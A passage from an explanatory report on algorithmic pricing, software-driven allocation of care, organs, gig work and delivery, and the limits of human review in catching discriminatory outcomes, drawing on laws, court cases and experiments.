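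Poorer people gain only if the software predicts that they will walk away from a high price. Many would walk away, because they have less to spend. But someone without a car may have only one grocery shop within reach, and a seller whose software estimates how likely people are to shop around could charge that person more. FTC staff expect the most harm where prices are opaque and buyers struggle to find another seller.

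### New York's notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act applies when a company uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price. According to the text on Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* page, the company must put this sentence beside the price, in capitals: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Personal data include anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device.

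The law exempts insurers, many financial institutions and lower prices for existing subscribers. Taxi and ride-hailing companies can also use a passenger's location without giving notice if they use it only to calculate the fare from distance and time. The attorney general must first warn a company and give it time to comply. If the company doesn't comply, a court can fine it up to $1,000 for each violation.

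The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the law. It argued that personalised pricing saves customers money and that the notice is compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, holding that the notice reasonably serves the state's interest in making sure consumers understand how companies set prices (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers' bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*). The law took effect a month later.

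The retailers appealed, and the appeal seems to still be undecided. WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting the retailers, calls the notice "ominous" and argues that New York hasn't shown any public harm. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supports the law.

### Does the notice change what people do?

Customers see the same notice whether they get a discount or pay extra. Groundwork Collaborative points out that it doesn't reveal which data the company used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. In the lamp example, the customer paying €16 would see the notice but still wouldn't know about the €14 price.

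There is little direct evidence on whether telling customers about a personalised price changes their behaviour. In a policy proposed in August 2026, the FTC suggests that informed customers might browse privately, hide their location or avoid the retailer. This is a reasonable guess, but the FTC doesn't present it as a finding.

Evidence on hidden fees is more encouraging. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which the ticket site StubHub showed some users its fees only at checkout. Those users spent about 20% more than users who saw the full price from the start. But users could compare the full price with other prices or with their budget, whereas New York's notice contains no number to compare.

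The notice could also work by making companies reluctant to show it. The retailers' lawsuit suggests that they expect customers to dislike it. If so, some shops may stop personalising prices, including some that mostly used data to give discounts.

Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, asked New Yorkers to report companies that don't disclose their use of algorithmic pricing. Customers can't easily spot these companies, because a price without a notice looks the same whether the shop is breaking the law or doesn't personalise prices.

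The FTC has proposed that companies disclose more. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), companies should disclose the basis for the personalisation and the types of data they used, wherever consumers reasonably expect prices not to depend on their personal data. A customer might then learn that a price depended on location, but the disclosure wouldn't show what other people were paying.

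Sam Levine, who now heads New York City's consumer protection department, suggested to Dayen that companies should have to advertise a price available to everybody, and that charging anyone more should count as deceptive. Customers could then compare their own price with the advertised one.

### Restricting the practice itself

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey went further in 2026 and restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set the prices they pay. New Jersey also barred shops for a year from adding electronic shelf labels, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports. Shops can change the prices on these labels remotely.

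New York's legislature passed its own ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June. Godoy (2026) reports in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* that the bill would stop companies from basing prices on data traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location. Loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as teachers and older people would remain legal. An analyst at Consumer Reports told Godoy that the bill improved on the Maryland and Connecticut laws but still had flaws.

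Before the vote, legislators removed a provision that would have let consumers sue, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the bill. As of 19 November, she was still considering it. Business groups were asking for a veto, and the attorney general's office was defending the bill (Clark, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, 2026).

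Cities have acted too. Seattle has banned personalised prices at large grocery chains from September 2027. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that the New York City Council voted 44–5 in November for a much broader ban. It covers most kinds of business, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation.

The table compares how New York State's current notice and its proposed ban would probably treat five practices.

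| Practice | Notice required now? | Under the proposed ban |
|---|---|---|
| Charging more because browsing data suggest a customer is in a hurry | Yes | Illegal |
| Showing random prices without using personal data | No | Legal |
| Showing new parents more expensive products first | No | Legal |
| Giving a loyalty member a personalised discount | Probably | Legal |
| Raising fares for everyone when it rains | No | Legal, with a notice |

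If Instacart's account is right, neither law would have covered its price tests. A lawyer could argue that Instacart needed data linked to an account or device to show each shopper the same price throughout the test, but this would stretch the idea of pricing based on personal data.

The exception for discounts could also weaken a ban. A shop could raise the lamp's list price to €16 and send the customer who compares a €2 voucher, and both customers would pay the same as before. Enforcers would then have to decide whether €16 was a real price. The Instacart tests suggest this could be difficult. All shoppers at one Safeway in Washington paid $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

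### Advertisers on Amazon

Professional buyers can have the same problem. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it had manipulated how it set prices for adverts on its shopping site and secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

Advertisers might not notice a hidden auction rule that raises the price they pay. The following example is a general illustration, not the complaint's account of what Amazon did. Suppose an advertiser bids $2.00 for a click, and the winner is supposed to pay the second-highest bid, which is $1.20. If the platform secretly adds a minimum price of $1.70, the advertiser pays $1.70, which is still less than it bid.

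An advertiser that tracks its spending carefully could see that clicks had become more expensive. But it can't see the other bids, and a competitor that started bidding $1.70 would produce the same bill.

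## Who gets work, care and delivery

Unlike shoppers and advertisers, who can check what they paid, a patient left out of a care programme by software or a courier given worse shifts may see no evidence of the loss. Allocation systems mostly hurt people by giving something to somebody else, so the loss shows up only when someone compares groups.

### A care programme that measured need by cost

American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, and many hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software predicted what each patient's care would cost and treated the patients with the highest predicted costs as the neediest.

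Cost looks like a reasonable proxy for need, because sick people use more care. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. If the cut-off is $8,000, only the first gets a place, even though the software predicted both costs correctly. (These figures are invented.)

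At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would have gone to different people.

The software did not use race as an input, and testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it because they also had patients' diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the scores with health instead of spending. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* notes that when they then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%. That test of a remedy doesn't show how many hospitals adopted it.

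Later, in 2024, the US health department banned organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". From May 2025 they also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital could make that search and still miss the care programme software, because cost isn't on the list of inputs. The general ban would still apply if somebody discovered the effect another way.

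American laboratories used to estimate kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier and set them back in the transplant queue. The national transplant network banned the adjustment in 2022, and hospitals then began crediting Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. By early 2024, more than 14,000 had received credit, averaging about two years, according to the Associated Press.

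### Livers and the five-year window

Britain's system for allocating livers is much more open, but people still disagree about whether it is fair. Until 2018, the health service offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, then introduced a national ranking. According to its page on the *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims are to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

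For most adults, the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as follows:

Score = estimated five-year survival with this liver − estimated five-year survival on the waiting list

The software ranks compatible patients by this difference, and centres receive offers in that order. The following example uses invented figures, with survival in years.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
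|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next five years, waiting | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Expected survival over the next five years, with the liver | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Score | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 26 | 10 |

The older patient comes first, although the younger one would gain far more years in total. The calculation caps each patient's gain at five years, so the decades a 30-year-old might live after a transplant don't count. Age can still raise the score if it lowers a patient's expected survival on the waiting list.

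*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports simulations, run before the scheme began, of three ways to rank patients: by survival on the list, by survival after a transplant, and by the difference between them. In the example, the first and third methods rank the 65-year-old highest, while the second ranks the 30-year-old highest. Choosing a method is both a moral and a statistical decision.

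After the change, older patients received a larger share of livers. Death rates became more equal across age groups, and fewer patients died soon after joining the waiting list. Supporters can therefore argue that the old arrangements had let too many older patients die waiting. Critics can reply that the scheme was supposed to give patients more years of life but counted only the first five. In 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were.

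A longer window would favour younger patients, but the predictions would be less reliable because doctors have followed fewer patients for that long. NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the scheme without settling this dispute. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to its monitoring report. The changes listed in its October 2025 policy cover the number of livers accepted at one time and the criteria for splitting livers, but not age or the five-year window.

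Doctors and patients noticed this effect partly because the formula is public and the health service reports on the results. The hospitals that bought the care programme software had no comparable figures.

### What Uber drivers learned from their own data

Uber's drivers in Britain used to receive a fixed share of each fare, most recently 75%. In early 2023 Uber began to set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. It calculates them from the time, the location, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors it hasn't disclosed. Drivers no longer saw what passengers paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

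Drivers got around this by using their right to a copy of their personal data. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange collected the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Binns, Stein and colleagues analysed these records in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). The table shows average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before fuel and other costs.

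| | Year before the change | Year after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only time on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These averages imply that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Longer unpaid waits would then explain roughly four-fifths of the fall in the first row. The averages understate the fall for established drivers, because those who joined after the change earned more. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

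Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable. Binns and colleagues found that its average share per trip did stay at 25%, but that it tended to take a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. In the drivers' data, Uber kept 38% more per hour of driving, before its other costs, than it did before February 2022.

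Pay also became harder for drivers to predict from experience. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. A model trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay, so the new system had patterns, but they no longer matched what drivers had learned over the years. TUC (2026), the federation of British trade unions, reports that workers on dynamic pay can receive different amounts for the same task and sometimes must accept or refuse a job without knowing what it pays.

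The data are good evidence that drivers' conditions got worse, but weaker evidence that the pricing software caused it. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and those who volunteered may have had more problems than most. Drivers also complained that Uber had recruited many more drivers, which could lengthen waits under any pricing system. The evidence on how Uber divides each fare is stronger, because the new system directly sets both the driver's pay and the passenger's price.

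### How Italian platforms ranked riders

Deliveroo's Italian riders booked their shifts through an app. Those with the best scores could start booking at 11 a.m., the next group at 3 p.m. and the rest at 5 p.m., after others had taken many of the good shifts. Purificato (2021) explains in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* that the score had two parts. Reliability fell when a rider neither cancelled a booked shift a day ahead nor logged in within its first 15 minutes. Participation counted how often a rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

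The system treated every missed shift the same, whether the rider was lazy, ill, looking after a child or on strike. The two parts could also reinforce each other. A rider who missed a shift could lose early access to bookings, then fail to book a Saturday evening shift, and so lose participation points as well.

Three local trade unions sued, and at the end of 2020 a court in Bologna held that the system was discriminatory. It interpreted the ban on discrimination over "belief" as covering trade union activity. The unions did not have to identify a rider who had lost a shift, because Italian law lets them act for a group whose members are not immediately identifiable. This avoids much of the problem the northern couriers would face under rules about individual decisions. The court awarded €50,000 in damages and ordered Deliveroo to publicise the ruling and change its algorithm, according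 to IOE's *Italy*. Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system two months earlier.

Italy's data protection regulator reached a similar practice through the GDPR. Foodinho, part of the delivery group Glovo, ranked its riders with an "excellence score" and allocated orders with a system called Jarvis. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* describes the 2021 decision, in which the regulator treated both systems as automated decision-making under Article 22. Foodinho could rely on the exception for contracts, but it had not given riders a way to reach a human, express their view or contest a decision. The regulator fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to check regularly that its algorithms' results were accurate and fair, which amounts to requiring outcome audits.

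A second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a rider in Florence, died in a road accident while making a delivery in October 2022. Newspapers reported that Foodinho had disconnected his account. The company told investigators that an employee had closed the account to stop others from using it, and that the system had then automatically sent him a standard message by mistake.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records the weights used to score riders in Florence: 45% for the number of orders delivered, 33% for customer ratings, 17% for working at busy times and 5% for missed shifts. The software rescaled each measure so that the lowest rider in the city got 0 and the highest got 5. If customer ratings in a city ran from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.8 would get 4 points and one with 4.2 would get only 1. After weighting, that small difference in ratings would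 put the second rider almost a full point out of five behind the first. A rider's score could also fall because other riders had improved.

The first fine and order against Foodinho were evidently not enough. The EU agency Eurofound (2024) reports that the company was later fined €5 million over its use of more than 35,000 couriers' data. Enforcement Tracker again lists the right to human intervention among the articles for the case. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the company chose to pay a reduced fine rather than contest the order, and it got another 90 days to make the changes.

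### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since written rules specifically for such systems in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers software that makes or supports decisions that significantly affect people who work through a platform, including decisions about access to jobs, the price of each job and the suspension of accounts. It applies even if a person makes the final decision, and most of its rules on algorithms also protect self-employed couriers.

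Platforms must:

- tell workers which data and main parameters the software uses and how important each one is, both when they start and before changes that affect their working conditions;
- evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives, including effects on equal treatment;
- change or stop using a system, if necessary, when this evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination;
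- have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account;
- explain decisions on request, and answer a request for review within two weeks.

Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether they will join union activity. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must pay reasonable costs for an expert to advise their representatives on major changes to the software.

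The rule about suspensions could require a lot of staff. Foodinho blocked 53,861 accounts in 2022, or about 148 a day, often for practical reasons such as an expired document. It sent the notices automatically.

The directive would help the northern couriers, who lost 3% of their orders when their platform changed its restaurant ranking, but perhaps only a little. The platform would have to disclose the categories of automated decision that affect workers "in any manner", which could include the ranking of restaurants. Couriers would then learn that the ranking existed, but not that it had moved orders south. The evaluation required every two years could reveal the loss if it compared districts. However, the directive refers to the impact of "individual decisions", which a platform might read as permission to study decisions one by one.

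Most workers can't use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. Germany had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, 2026). The European Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). Trade unions fear that some governments will use the change to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

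About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Those in the 23 states that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, because a directive binds only governments until they turn it into national law.

### Neighbourhoods without fast delivery

A delivery company can also disadvantage customers by where it chooses to operate. In 2016 Bloomberg compared Amazon's same-day delivery areas with census data. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered the service. In Boston the service left out Roxbury, a mainly Black district, but covered the neighbourhoods all around it.

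Amazon said it didn't use race. It chose areas by factors such as distance from a warehouse and the number of subscribers to Prime, its paid membership scheme. Using subscriber numbers could create a feedback loop, because people have less reason to subscribe in a district without fast delivery, and the low numbers then make the district look like a poor place to offer it. It is unclear how far software, rather than managers, drew the boundaries. After the article appeared, Amazon promised to extend the service to Roxbury, the Bronx and the South Side of Chicago.

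A customer in Roxbury could see that Amazon didn't offer same-day delivery there, but not that the gaps in service followed racial lines across several cities. Bloomberg's reporters found the pattern because Amazon's website let them check one ZIP code after another.

Delivery can also get worse without any visible boundary. In December 2024 the attorney general of the District of Columbia sued Amazon over deliveries to two postcodes in the east of Washington with nearly 50,000 Prime members. The complaint alleges that in 2022 Amazon secretly replaced its own delivery vans there with slower outside carriers. The share of Prime parcels arriving within two days allegedly fell from 72% in 2021 to 24% in 2023, compared with 75% in the rest of the city. Amazon replied that it had acted to protect drivers from crime. The lawsuit relies on consumer law and concerns what Amazon told its paying members,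 so it wouldn't help people who had never subscribed.

### Traffic on side streets

Navigation apps can affect people who don't use them. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour use a motorway, where the journey takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 100 cars, or 20 minutes in total. A route along a side street takes 13 minutes plus one more for every 25 cars. If an app sends each driver the fastest way, 140 cars an hour will move to the side street, and both routes will then take 18.6 minutes.

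Each driver saves 1.4 minutes, or about 23 hours in total for each hour of traffic. The people on the side street get 140 more cars an hour, with the noise and danger they bring. The app's objective is the driver's journey time, which doesn't include these effects on residents. The residents haven't interacted with the app or seen its output, and it has made no decision about them.

Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications*, modelled the effect of routing apps and found that wider use can move traffic from main roads to smaller ones. In January 2018 Leonia, a New Jersey town near a busy bridge to New York, responded to such traffic by closing about 60 streets to most outsiders at rush hour. A judge struck down the closures that summer.

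It is harder to say how much traffic the apps add in practice. Drivers looked for short cuts long before smartphones, and a side street can also get busier because the main road is more crowded. A town can count the cars on its streets, but only the app companies know which drivers were following an app's directions.

### Did people allocate more fairly?

These systems also save time, fuel and probably lives. UPS, the American parcel company, has estimated that its route-planning software saves about 100 million miles of driving and 10 million gallons of fuel a year. *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) found that Uber drivers in Los Angeles had a passenger for 64% of the miles they drove, compared with 41% for taxi drivers. Better matching means less empty driving, though the British data suggest that drivers don't always keep the benefit.

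Human allocation also had biases. In the old liver system, a patient's chances depended partly on where they lived. In an experiment for *Ridehail Revolution* (2018), Anne Brown sent riders of different races on about 1,700 trips in Los Angeles. Taxi drivers were 73% more likely to cancel on Black riders than on white ones, and Black riders who got a taxi waited 6 to 15 minutes longer. With Uber and Lyft, the difference in waiting time was under two minutes.

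Automatic matching may have helped because drivers couldn't choose passengers by sight, but they could still refuse a trip the software assigned. In an earlier experiment in Boston, Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with names that sounded African American.

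## Can a human reviewer notice the harm?

Uber drivers in Boston cancelled more often on passengers with African American-sounding names, overruling software and making the service less fair. Human review deliberately gives people the power to overrule software, in the hope that they will correct its mistakes. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, the GDPR's right to human intervention and the Platform Work Directive all rely to some extent on people doing so. A reviewer might well spot a wrongly refused loan, but is much less likely to notice refusals becoming slightly more common in one part of town.

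### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human review think it can work if the reviewer has enough authority, time and information. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if they have four things:

- causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or at least what follows from it;
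- epistemic access, meaning they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it;
- self-control, meaning they can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk (a racist who oversees university admissions could use an override to do harm).

Someone who has the power to change an outcome, access to the relevant information, and self-control is morally responsible for the result. On this account, we can fairly blame a reviewer who had all three and did nothing, but not one who had only four seconds for each case.

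Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of human oversight as a matter of degree and list conditions that help or hinder it. Practising on examples of the system's errors can help people recognise such errors later. Conflicting roles make the job harder, as when a manager has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Some safeguards can backfire. For example, reviewers who have to file a report each time they overrule the software may stop overruling it.

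People can use information that the software lacks. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A loan officer can ask why an applicant's income fell last year, while a credit model may have only the income figure.

### The case against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

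Green argues that all three approaches depend on something people mostly can't do. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the software proposes. Officials with real discretion often overrule the software when they shouldn't. American judges, for example, frequently rejected a risk tool's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. The policies that require meaningful oversight don't define it, and the measures they suggest, such as explaining the software's output, have a poor record in experiments.

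Green also objects that human review makes bad software seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be reliable. Requiring review can also shift the blame for a bad system from the leaders who bought it to the staff who operate it.

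He would require agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't want them to leave everything to software. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece by researchers, makes a similar case for testing. Testing seems reasonable, because experiments show that human review works much better in some settings than in others.

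### People who follow wrong advice

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was wrong. Half the teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and the others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the grade, and told the rest that an AI system had. The screen showed which of the five answers were correct.

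When the grade was too harsh and teachers thought a colleague had given it, they ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade. When they thought it came from AI, the gap was 1.6 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference when the grade was too generous.

The teachers corrected much of the three-point error, but they left more of it in place when the harsh grade seemed to come from a machine. They could work out the right answer from the screen, which reviewers usually can't do. In a real classroom, uncertainty and tiredness could make teachers rely on the software more or become more suspicious of it.

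*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians used an AI tool to classify heart sounds while researchers reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Since the tool was always wrong by the end, they must have rejected its advice more than half the time at that point. But only 12.5% mentioned without being asked that the tool had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. However, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

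A common proposal is to make reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's. But in the final stage, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Earlier research that Sterz and colleagues cite was more encouraging, so the method's value may depend on the task.

Wrong advice can do damage even when a tool is useful overall. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance on average, but they abandoned correct judgements after incorrect advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

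### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory software. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

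Earlier, 528 members of the public had played the applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done more sums or repaid more. One group of professionals decided without AI. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI's recommendations could lead them to discriminate.

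The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair AI didn't remove nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

Participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. At that rate, someone judging 12 such pairs would pick the higher-graded applicant 6.6 times on average, compared with 6 by chance. Anyone watching a single professional would probably have concluded that the AI hardly mattered, yet across hundreds of people it changed which gender was at a disadvantage.

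EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but it paid participants for picking good performers, not for being fair, so many may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Many real reviewers may lack them too. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

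People followed the software much more closely in an American experiment. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes how 528 people picked candidates for 16 jobs with help from simulated AI. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. Unlike the applicants in the European study, the main candidates were equally qualified, so participants had less reason to disagree with the AI. Bias was 13% lower among people who first took a test meant to reveal unconscious associations, which would still leave most of the bias in place.

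Reviewers may also misjudge how much the AI influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

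Both methods were reasonable, so the analysts weren't accepting mistakes. But the result matters when a company must prove that its reviewers make independent judgments. Colorado's attorney general adopted the final rules for the state's automated decision law on 19 November and kept a version of the draft's presumption of influence. Staney (2026) writes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the presumption applies to any score an employer reviewed before or while making a hiring decision, and that to rebut it, the employer will need evidence that the recruiter considered other information, had enough time and was free to reject the score. A recruiter's own account of their reasons would be weak evidence by itself.

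### When people do catch errors

Human review has also worked in some cases. Green cites an evaluation of software that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over when their automated cars were heading into danger. In both cases people could check the software against another source of information, such as a caller's account of a family or the view through the windscreen.

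Companies can also reserve human attention for the cases where it is most useful. Sterz and colleagues describe software that produces a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software acts alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from this set.

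Reviewers may become less able to notice harm if they get out of practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems erodes the skills overseers need. A very reliable system makes this worse, because it gives people good reason to pay attention to something else.

### Why a careful reviewer misses a small shift

All these experiments concern errors that a person could in principle find by reviewing a single case, but back-end optimisation often does harm that exists only across many cases.

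Suppose a lender's software approves 50% of applicants from one district and 48% from another, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. For every 100 applicants from the second district, it refuses 52 instead of 50. A loan officer who reads all 52 files can't tell which two refusals are extra, and each refusal may look defensible.

The officer would have to count. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed from each group is roughly

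n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This standard is stricter than the one used for the couriers, which would miss a real effect of two standard errors about half the time. For rates of 50% and 48%, n is about 9,800. The table shows how long one officer would need at 50 cases a day, split equally between the districts.

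| Approval rates | Cases per group | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 90 | 4 |
| 50% and 40% | 380 | 15 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 62 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 | 390 |

An officer who kept count could find a gap of 20 percentage points within a week. A two-point gap would take more than a year and a half to find, and the lender might replace the model several times before then. If only a tenth of the applicants came from the second district, the officer would need about 54,000 cases in total, or nearly 1,100 days, to find the same gap.

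Even an officer who reads every file perfectly won't find the gap without also recording each applicant's district and comparing the totals, which isn't part of judging a case.

### Too few cases

Hiring more reviewers only partly solves this problem. Ten loan officers could review the 19,600 cases in about 39 days, but each would see only a tenth of them, so somebody would still have to combine their records.

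Software could also choose which cases people review. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that sets aside job applicants whom the AI has clearly assessed fairly, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. This is a good way to find rare, serious mistakes, but not the two extra refusals in 100, which look like all the others, so the tool would probably set them aside. The cases that remain also aren't a random sample, so their approval rates could be misleading.

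Finding a small shift therefore requires auditing outcomes rather than improving case review. The lender's database already holds every decision, and once it also records applicants' districts, comparing approval rates by district takes seconds.

### Cases without the alternatives

A nurse who checked the patients the care programme software selected would have found that they were ill and needed help. The sicker Black patients below the cut-off would not have been on the nurse's list.

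Better design can partly fix this. A hospital could mix some rejected patients into each batch and hide the scores until the nurse has judged who needs help most. A lender could show reviewers what its previous model would have decided. The Joint Research Centre's experiment always showed applicants in pairs, so participants at least knew whom they were turning down.

Reviewers can compare a decision with its alternatives only when there are few of them. Ten orders can be assigned to ten couriers, one each, in about 3.6 million ways, and giving one courier a different order means changing another courier's. A dispatcher who compared the chosen courier with the runner-up still wouldn't see that a new restaurant ranking had moved the order to the other side of the city. To see that, the platform would have to run the old and new rankings on the same demand, or try each on a different group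 of customers, and compare where the orders went.

### No time to act

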